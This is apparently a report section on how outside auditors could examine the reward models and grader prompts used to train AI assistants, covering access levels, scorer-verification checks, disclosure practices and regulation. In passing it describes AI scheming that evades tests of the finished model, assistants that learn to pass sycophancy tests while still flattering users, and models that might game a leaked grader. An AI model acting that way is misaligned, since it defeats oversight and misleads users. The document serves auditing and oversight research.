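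An assistant and its scorer are separate models, so an auditor with all the assistant's weights still can't see how the scorer rates a reply. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access for outside evaluators in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Even at the highest level, their lists of model access and model information include neither reward models nor grader prompts. They focused on what an assistant can do, which evaluators can test without knowing what training rewarded.

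### From method to minimum access

| Method | Minimum access |
|---|---|
| Testing the assistant for flattery, referrals or encouragement of reliance | Finished model |
| Deriving predictions from the developer's stated aims | Published specification |
| Finding criteria that a grader prompt includes or omits | Grader prompt text |
| Rewording or deleting clauses, or swapping the grading model | Grader prompt text, plus the model's name and settings if outsiders can use that model |
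| Counterfactual pairs, double rewriting and two-way tests | Scores on submitted responses |
| Evolutionary search, rubric search and scoring every one-word reply | Scores in large numbers |
| Extracting principles and finding measurable preferences | Preference data |
| Checking whether a reward model departs from its labels | Preference data and scores |
| Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and gradients | Reward-model weights, or a way to run code on them without copying them |
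| Best-of-N on the total reward | Mixture of signals, and responses from the model at the start of training |
| Tracking a trait during training | Training samples or intermediate checkpoints |

An outside auditor can do more without the developer's help on an AI grader than on a reward model. If the developer publishes the full grader prompt, the settings and the dated release of a publicly available model, the auditor can rebuild the grader and produce her own scores. A reward model has no prompt to rebuild it from, so even with the preference data she could only train a substitute, which might differ from the original because reward models inherit some values from the base model.

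The methods also differ in how many scores they need. Testing one trait on 200 prompts takes 800 scores if each prompt has a pair of responses and two controls. Scoring every one-word reply to a single question takes about 256,000 scores for a Gemma-based reward model. A limit of 10,000 scores would allow a dozen single-trait tests but not the one-word test.

### What each kind of access settles

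| Access | Question it can answer | Claim that stays unverifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model only | Does the assistant flatter users or encourage reliance? | That a particular scorer caused this |
| Published specification | Does the assistant behave as the developer says it should? | That training rewarded what the specification asks for |
| Grader prompt text | Which criteria did the developer write down, and does any concern dependence? | How the grading model applies the criteria |
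| Scores on submitted responses | Which conception of user benefit best predicts the scores, and on which prompts? | That training used this scorer, and that no other signal outweighed it |
| Preference data with labelling instructions | Could labellers express a preference about dependence, and what did the developer tell them to prefer? | That the reward model learned the same preference |
| Reward-model weights | Does the score depend on an internal signal for validating the user? | That training used these weights, and how much they counted |
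| Mixture of signals with training samples | Did the total reward favour a trait, and did the trait spread? | That the records are complete, and that users benefited |

These kinds of access can't be ranked from least to most informative. Having the reward model's weights lets an auditor compute any score but doesn't show what the labellers chose. The preference data records those choices but doesn't include scores.

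Labelling instructions help an auditor tell labellers' habits from the developer's decisions. Suppose the labels favour confident replies. If the developer told labellers to reward confidence, the preference is the developer's policy, and the auditor can compare it with the specification. If the developer told them to reward honest doubt, they departed from the instructions, and the developer may not know.

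### The least access that would settle the main question

The main question is which conception of user benefit a developer's training rewards, and whether it matches the specification. To answer it, an auditor needs at least permission to submit prompts and responses of her choosing and read the scores they would have earned in training. That could be enough without access to the weights, the preference data or the grader prompt.

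Asking to read the grader prompt is a smaller request than asking for scores, but the auditor learns less from it. The prompt would not have revealed the penalty for referrals that Eshuijs and colleagues found, but a few hundred scored pairs would have. Preference data is also insufficient, because a reward model's scores can differ from its training labels. Access to the weights would show more about how a reward model reaches its scores, which helps with repairs, but an auditor doesn't need it to see which of two responses scores higher.

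An auditor with only score access can also find preferences she hasn't thought of. Wang and colleagues used only scores to find the preference for triple spaces, and open models wrote the responses. But this kind of search needs many more scores than a test of one trait, so a tight limit on the number of scores could rule it out.

The scores have to cover the total reward. As the invented weights for the GPT-4o update showed, flattery can start to pay without either signal changing. A developer can compute the total for an auditor's responses without disclosing the weights. If it also shows her the separate scores, she can work the weights out. Suppose one response scores 2.0 on the primary signal and 1.0 on user ratings, for a total of 1.7, and another scores 1.0 and 3.0, for a total of 1.6. If a and b are the weights, then

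2.0a + 1.0b = 1.7

1.0a + 3.0b = 1.6

and the only solution is a = 0.7 and b = 0.3. With K signals in a weighted sum, K suitable responses are enough. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret could show her only the totals. She could then tell whether flattery raises the reward, but not which signal is responsible.

An auditor would also need a list of the reward signals and the prompts to which each applies. The reward that favoured goblins applied only under the Nerdy personality's instructions, so an auditor who scored replies to ordinary prompts would have missed it. With the list, she would have known to include those instructions.

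### Confirming that the audited scorer is the one used in training

Score access fails if the scorer that rates the auditor's pairs was not used to train the assistant. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that developers may have a commercial reason to swap model versions between an outside test and release. A developer could similarly give the auditor a reward model based on expert labels after training the assistant on one based on user ratings. A company that replaced its reward model several times during a project could also give the auditor the wrong one by mistake.

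Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that discloses nothing about the model. Someone still has to check that the identifier belongs to the version in use, and Bucknall and colleagues expect cryptography might eventually guarantee this. A hash function, for example, turns a file of any size into a short string, and even a small change to the file produces a different string. Before training starts, a developer could give the auditor a hash of the reward model's weights, or of the grader prompt and settings. The auditor could later compare it with a hash computed from the files the training system loaded, without reading the files herself.

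Replaying part of the training run is another check. The auditor picks training records at random, each with a prompt, a response and the score it received, and has the scorer she audited rate them again. If the developer used a different scorer for 5% of the records, the chance that n random records include none of these is

(1 − 0.05)^n,

which is 4.6% when n is 60. So 60 records give her about a 95% chance of drawing at least one that exposes the substitution. If the other scorer rated only 1% of the records, she would need about 300. The calculation assumes that the two scorers give noticeably different scores, that the auditor chooses the records, and that the developer hasn't altered or withheld any. If the scorer is an AI grader, she should first measure how often it agrees with itself.

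An auditor therefore needs at least a small random sample of training records along with the scores. How much she can then claim depends on how far she relies on the developer's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. The third column below applies these levels to a scorer. The costs are the paper's rough estimates for audits of whole systems, so auditing one scorer might cost less.

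| Level | Basis of the audit | What an auditor could report about a scorer | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access, limited documents and the company's statements | The scorer the company supplied favours a trait, and the company states that it used this scorer | Typically weeks; $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Sampled training records match the scorer | Months; about $1 million or more |
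| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models and continuous monitoring | No major training run used an undisclosed scorer | Several years; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Inspections and tamper-evident records designed to catch deception | The same, even if the company had tried to hide one | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend that every frontier developer meet at least AAL-1 and that the most advanced ones reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors themselves verify that the system they examined is the one deployed, so answering the main question requires about that level. It would not expose a careful fraud, because AAL-2 auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are representative.

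An audit result can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want findings to include the conditions under which they hold and to expire when those conditions change. For a scorer, the conditions would include the reward model's version, the grader prompt, the grading model and the weight given to each signal.

Reports should state what access the auditor had, but few do so fully. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rated 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how well they described the evaluators' access and resources, and the average score was 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 2. Without that description, a reader can't tell whether a finding such as "we found no preference for flattery" is based on a grader prompt or on thousands of scores.

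### Examining the training run

Auditors could examine scorers as part of a wider inspection of training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) proposes that outsiders examine the training run as well as the finished model. Apollo tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing misaligned goals while deliberately hiding intentions or abilities from the developer. It argues that a schemer can pass tests of the finished model if it chooses carefully when to misbehave and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. Apollo thinks the same model would probably have shown its goals openly earlier in training, but is very uncertain about this.

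The proposal has three parts:

- Checkpoint tests examine versions of the model saved during training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests for the evaluator, or let the evaluator query the checkpoints and follow up on the results.
- Data inspections examine what went into training. In roughly increasing order of sensitivity, these are example responses, reinforcement learning environments and reward models, and recorded training samples.
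- Process reviews examine the developer's decisions. The developer records what it noticed during the run and how it responded, for instance by adding data or replacing a faulty grader.

Some of Apollo's reasoning doesn't apply to user benefit. A flattering assistant usually has no incentive to hide its flattery, so tests of the finished model can find it. Those tests can't identify the cause, but the three parts help with that.

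Testing checkpoints can show when flattery increased. Apollo suggests starting with two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, and having the developer share only the data used between them. An auditor of user benefit could request only the reward signals and samples from that part of training. Inspecting them could then show whether one faulty signal caused the flattery or many datasets each contributed a little. Apollo warns that developers' staff will feel pressure to conclude that a failure is easy to diagnose and fix.

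A process review of the GPT-4o update might have shown several changes that each looked harmless. Such a review could also show whether a developer had trained a model to pass a particular test without fixing the underlying problem. If the developer adds training examples whenever an assistant fails a sycophancy test, the assistant may learn to pass while flattering users in ways the test doesn't cover. Apollo says nobody yet knows how much of this repeated correction is acceptable.

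Apollo argues that developers already look for faults that damage the product, so outsiders add most where the developer has less reason to look. That argument does apply here. Flattery is a good example, since the users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the update that the company later withdrew. Apollo also expects its assessments not to delay releases, because they can run alongside training.

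Apollo Research's later *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. That format suits scorers well. For example, a developer might claim that no signal in a run raises the total reward for endorsing a false medical belief, and an auditor could try to refute this with counterfactual pairs.

### Information in bulk and information in a sentence

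Apollo distinguishes two kinds of valuable information. Diffuse information, such as training data, is valuable to a competitor only in bulk. A developer can protect it by keeping the analysis on its own computers and limiting how much data leaves them. Concentrated information, such as an algorithmic detail, fits in a few sentences. An evaluator can remember it despite any network controls, so developers rely on non-disclosure agreements.

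Preference data, reward-model weights and individual scores are mostly diffuse. The weights given to each signal and any unusual clause in a grader prompt are concentrated, since values such as 0.7 and 0.3 fit in a sentence. The lowest level of access therefore exposes mainly diffuse information, if the developer shows only totals and limits the number of queries.

Preference data can stay with the developer while an auditor studies it. In what Apollo calls a confidentiality-preserving data inspection, the evaluator sends grading prompts, and the developer runs them on its training data and returns only the scores. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether labellers had a chance to express a preference about users' reliance on the assistant. Her prompt asks which of two responses does more to help the user manage without the assistant. In this invented example, the developer runs it on 100,000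 pairs and reports no difference in 97,000. In the other 3,000, labellers chose the response that did more to encourage independence 1,400 times, or 47%. She learns that only 3% of the pairs could reveal such a preference and that labellers were almost evenly divided on those.

The result depends on whether the developer runs the prompt honestly and on how the grading model interprets "manage without the assistant". Apollo says that refining such prompts will almost certainly require some raw data. It suggests returning only the highest-scoring examples, or those on which different grading models disagree most.

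### Objections to access

Developers object that access would expose trade secrets. Bucknall and colleagues note that human-feedback datasets are expensive to assemble, so developers have a commercial reason to keep them private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), posted on 15 October, gives commercial sensitivity as one reason for not publishing training information. It also announces that the company has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Developers can evidently let outsiders see sensitive material, as companies in other industries do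 with financial auditors.

Publication terms are harder to agree on. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and existing contracts can bar them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, though it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over the full text and redacts only confidential information. One person told Reuters that information developers treat as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging risk.

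An auditor's findings about a scorer could overlap almost completely with the training method its developer wants to keep confidential. For example, "training rewards agreement with frightened users" describes both. The auditor could reduce this conflict by agreeing with the developer in advance that she may publish win rates on responses she wrote. These would show how the scorer treats her text without disclosing its prompt, weights or data.

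Access also creates security risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report supported by Google, list seven categories of risk, some of which also apply to scorers. Someone could query a model enough times to train a copy on its answers, or learn enough about its training methods to build something similar. Stolen passwords, accidental leaks and accounts left open after an audit could affect any outside access. Hurel and colleagues' recommendations include granting the least access necessary and ending it on time. For the 800-score test, a small quota and an account that expires would cover much of the risk. The 800 scores are also few compared with the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF.

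A leaked grader prompt might also help others game the scorer. Ordinary users can't submit responses to a training grader, but future models might read the prompt in their training data. In the auditing game, researchers used many documents about reward-model biases as well as further training, so one leaked prompt would probably have a much weaker effect. Still, the risk is a reason for developers to share current prompts with auditors in confidence and publish them only after retiring them. Published audit findings carry the same risk, so a developer should have time to repair a scorer before the auditor publishes its weaknesses.

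Auditors also need privacy, because a developer that sees their test pairs could train its scorer to pass them. Bucknall and colleagues compare this danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software recognised test conditions and changed how the emission controls worked. An auditor who uses the developer's interface has to trust the developer not to record her queries. She has even less privacy if she sends grading prompts for the developer to run, since the developer then has the prompts.

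Anthropic once said that it could have helped an outside evaluator find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the evaluator's approach, which is an argument for letting developers see the tests. Bucknall and colleagues reply that giving evaluators better access and information would bring many of the same benefits while preserving their independence. They suggest a neutral intermediary that can see both sides' material, and secure hardware that keeps each side's secrets from the other. The hardware isn't ready for routine use. Brundage and colleagues report a trial involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it covered only small systems that were not in production.

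Until such tools mature, an auditor can split her test pairs in half. She shows the developer one half so that its staff can point out mistakes, and submits the other half only after the developer has committed to a version of the scorer. If the scorer does much better on the half the developer saw, she has reason to suspect that somebody adjusted the scorer to pass the test.

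## What developers disclose about their graders and what rules require

An auditor who has no agreement with a developer can only use what the developer has made public. The relevant material is the specification, the grader prompts used in training, the rubrics used to evaluate finished models, and the reward model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic publish specifications, and makers of open reward models publish weights. No large commercial developer is known to have published the grader prompts it currently uses to train its assistants.

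### Developer by developer

OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and the clinicians' rubrics in HealthBench, which test finished models. It has come closest to describing its training signals in the work of Sodhi and colleagues, who printed parts of the rubrics that their search recovered from two user-preference reward models. These rubrics are approximations, and the researchers don't mention whether OpenAI used either reward model to train a released product. The excerpts still contain details that no specification would include. For example, an early rubric for the experts' reward model capped one of the scores for responses that offered a mental health analysis. Later rubrics dropped most such caps, and outsiders can't tell whether the reward model itself penalizes these responses.

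Sodhi and colleagues also studied a reward model for web pages, trained on people's judgments of appearance. Between two pages with the same content, it preferred the one with the stronger layout, even though that page had broken buttons. OpenAI shares more with some outsiders before it publishes. When it wrote about a fault in some of its training graders, it answered the main questions raised in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, but withheld the scale of its reinforcement learning, which it considered commercially sensitive.

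Anthropic publishes its constitution and has released Petri, an open-source tool for testing finished models, along with the instructions for its AI judge. Its 2022 paper on Constitutional AI is the best-known exception to the practice of keeping training prompts private. The paper printed the principles behind the method, but they date from an early research model, so they don't show what graders reward in current Claude models. Anthropic has also released the HH-RLHF preference data, but outsiders can't query the reward models behind Claude.

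Google and Meta disclose less about their aims than OpenAI and Anthropic do. *Make The Prompt Public*, a 2025 post by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, named only OpenAI and Anthropic as companies known to have released their specifications. According to Stanford University (2025), Google was late in publishing the main documents on Gemini 2.5, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Both have been more open with weights. A 2025 assessment by the Future of Life Institute credits Meta with releasing the weights of its frontier model and Google with releasing those of the smaller Gemma 3, but these models are assistants, not reward models.

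xAI made the system prompt of its Grok assistant public in 2025. A system prompt tells the assistant how to behave in a conversation and gives no instructions to the grader that scored it in training. In Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, researchers at the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models found no information about what xAI tells the people who create its training data. The privacy policy allows xAI to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to improve its service, but doesn't specify whether a reward model learns from them.

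Outsiders can score any response with an open reward model, such as the Skywork model that Wang and colleagues audited, but the makers of these models often don't state what they consider good for the user. OpenAI and Anthropic do publish such statements, but outsiders can't query their graders.

The other published training prompts also come from research. The UltraFeedback project released the instructions that GPT-4 followed when it rated responses for this public preference dataset, and Eshuijs and colleagues published the prompts for their small models. So developers rarely publish training grader prompts, at least for commercial assistants.

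### What the Transparency Index asks

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic survey of disclosure, barely covers graders. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had made others stricter. The scores also describe models that companies have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3.

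No indicator requires a company to disclose its grader prompts, its reward models or the weight given to each reward signal. Under the notes on energy use, a company should make clear whether its figure includes the energy used to train reward models, but it could earn the energy point without describing what those models reward.

Six indicators come closest to covering the idea of user benefit behind a scorer. The scores below come from Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3.

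| Indicator | What the company has to disclose | OpenAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Model stages | Every stage of development | 0 |
| Model objectives | The learning objective of each stage | 0 |
| Instructions for data generation | What it tells people who create training data | 0 |
| Feedback mechanisms | How users give feedback, with a summary of what they report | 0 |
| Permitted, restricted and prohibited behaviours | At least two of the three categories | 1 |
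| Response characteristics | How it wants the model to respond | 1 |

OpenAI earned the last two points for its Model Spec. It did not earn the point for feedback because it published no summary of its thumbs ratings, the kind of rating used for a reward signal in the GPT-4o update. The Index credits OpenAI for stating its aims but not for explaining how it trains models to meet them.

A developer could get full marks on these indicators and still tell an auditor little. In the Index's example of a good answer on objectives, human-feedback training "aligns model outputs with human preference judgments". That answer doesn't reveal whose judgments these are or what the company asked people to prefer.

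Wan and colleagues call the 34 indicators on training data, computing power and methods "upstream." The average upstream score was 9.2. IBM earned all 34 points, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes it as the only company that lets outside parties such as auditors see its training data. OpenAI earned one upstream point, for describing its web crawler, and neither Anthropic nor xAI earned more than three.

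Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to aim for a high one. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports on themselves, down from 74% in 2024.

### Whether to publish the prompts

If developers published their grader prompts, outsiders could check them for missing criteria and rebuild the graders. Sodhi and colleagues similarly argue that a rubric recovered from a reward model can serve as "an auditable spec for the objective", because it exposes faults that are hard to find otherwise.

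AI Futures Project asks AI companies to publish their models' specifications and system prompts, but not all of their training data. Its post followed an incident in which Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, apparently because somebody had added an instruction to its system prompt. A public system prompt would expose a sudden change like that. A company willing to take longer could build a bias into the model through fine-tuning, so the group wants the specification published too. By its account, people and AI systems turn the specification into thousands of questions and answers, then train the model on them for weeks or months. The group thinks it would be impractical for companies to release all of this material or for outsiders to sort through it.

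A company could publish one specification and train on another. AI Futures Project replies that regulators, investors and journalists punish explicit lies more harshly than silence, and that whistleblower laws would encourage staff to report a secret specification. This is a good answer to deception, the group's main fear. Its examples are political manipulation, hidden advertising and executives who want an AI loyal to themselves.

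But audits of scorers usually find faults that don't involve a lie. OpenAI's Model Spec was already public when the company launched the flattering GPT-4o update, so a whistleblower would have had no secret specification to report. A reader similarly commented under the post that many biases come from human-feedback training and the quality of fine-tuning data. Even with a published specification, auditors would still need evidence about the scorer.

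The objection about bulk also applies less to grader prompts than to a whole training process. A general prompt may be a paragraph long, like the one Zheng and colleagues published. Rubrics written separately for each training prompt could fill thousands of pages, but a developer could release the instructions for writing them and a random sample of the rubrics.

Developers withhold rubrics and grader prompts mainly for commercial reasons, because expert-written rubrics are expensive and competitors could copy them quickly. This reason carries less weight for a criterion that only restates the public specification, or for a prompt the developer no longer uses. Developers can also reasonably worry about gaming, and about criteria that describe dangerous material. AI Futures Project would accept redactions in specifications if the company explained them and outside experts checked them, and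 the same arrangement would work for grader prompts. Some companies that declined to take part in the Index gave less persuasive reasons. One considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for a business that sells to enterprises, and another was too busy.

### What laws and voluntary commitments require

Current rules mostly concern severe risks, and none clearly requires a developer to publish what its graders reward.

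| Rule or commitment | Could it reach a grader? | User benefit or severe risks? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, through documents that regulators can request | Mainly broad risks to society, with bans on some harm to users |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Only where the grader affects catastrophic risk | Severe risks |
| California's companion chatbot law | Not directly | Some protection for vulnerable users |
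| White House accord | Possibly, through an outside auditor | No stated duty on user benefit in press reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if their access includes training systems | Depends on what they choose to examine |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to disclose what their graders reward. Companies that provide general-purpose models must keep technical documentation covering their training methods, main design choices and what the model is designed to optimize for. The European Commission's AI Office can request these documents, and the Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026. A regulator could reasonably ask what a reward signal favours, because the signal is part of what training optimizes. But the Act doesn't mention reward models or AI graders, and a company might try to satisfy it with an answer as general as "human preferences".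 The public sees much less, mainly a summary of the training content.

The Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques or exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, where this distorts their behaviour and causes significant harm. A scorer that rewarded agreement with frightened users could contribute to such a system. The ban probably would not cover ordinary flattery.

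Companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on the Index than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Little evidence so far suggests that signing makes a company more open about training.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in one of a few listed ways, such as through help with biological weapons. The harm from an assistant that slowly made millions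 of users more dependent on it would not meet that definition, because it doesn't come from a single incident.

A second California law, in force since the same month, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to crisis services, and must remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. The law regulates the service and leaves the training method to the operator. It could still influence graders, since developers have a reason to reward crisis referrals. An auditor would then want to check whether the grader also rewards these referrals when users are only tired or sad.

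The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump and six technology executives had signed the White House accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company could legally refuse an auditor's request to see its grader.

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit embedded evaluators, who could learn the most about graders because their employee-like access could include grader prompts and training records. They may not use that access to study user benefit, however. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts the claims that evaluators usually test into three kinds: what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how models compare. A footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate propensities,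 meaning what a model tends to do. Flattery and encouraging reliance are both propensities, so the developers' existing advice to evaluators gives little guidance on either.

### A disclosure template for one grader

Some of what a disclosure needs is already routine. OpenAI's documentation for customers who fine-tune its models lists the settings that define a grader: the input messages, the grading model, the range of scores, the pass threshold, and sampling settings such as temperature and seed. This list leaves out the grader's purpose, its share of the total reward, and any evidence of what it rewards.

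The table below adds those items and fills them in for an invented grader that scores personal advice.

| Item | What the developer discloses | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The prompts it scores, its share of training samples and its dates of use | Advice on relationships and work; 4% of samples; March to May |
| Aim | The specification clause it serves, and the choice made where the clause is open | Pushback on plans against the user's interests; one sentence of concern earns credit, further ones don't |
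| Prompt | The full text, with any rubric | Two pages |
| Input | What the grader sees besides the response | The current conversation, but no earlier ones |
| Model and settings | The dated release, temperature and other settings | A named public model, temperature 0 |
| Output | Rating or comparison, the scale and the treatment of repeat runs | Rating from 1 to 10, average of three runs |
| Place in the total reward | The other signals and their weights | This grader 0.3, user ratings 0.2, general reward model 0.5 |
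| Tests | Win rates for named traits by kind of prompt, with the pairs used | Praise wins 52% on sound plans and 58% on flawed ones |
| Changes | Each version and the reason for it | Criterion on referrals reworded in April |
| Redactions | What is missing, why, and who checked it | One line on methods of self-harm, checked by two outside clinicians |

Several entries would help an auditor before she ran any test. From the input entry, she could tell that this grader can't notice requests repeated across conversations, such as those for replies to the sister. The test entry shows that praise does better on flawed plans than on sound ones, a concern the grader's aim wouldn't suggest. She would need to know how many pairs were tested before treating the six-point difference as real.

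If the developer considers the weights confidential, it can report win rates under the total reward instead. If it will publish only part of the table, the scope and test results are more useful than the prompt, since the prompt doesn't determine how the grading model applies it. Even if the developer publishes the table only after retiring the grader, outsiders can still compare the grader with the assistant it helped train.

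A reward model has no prompt, so in the template the developer would instead describe the base model, the instructions to labellers, and the traits on which responses in the preference data differed too rarely for the labels to show a preference. The developer could also include a rubric recovered from the reward model, provided that it reported how often using the rubric leads to a different choice of response than using the reward model.
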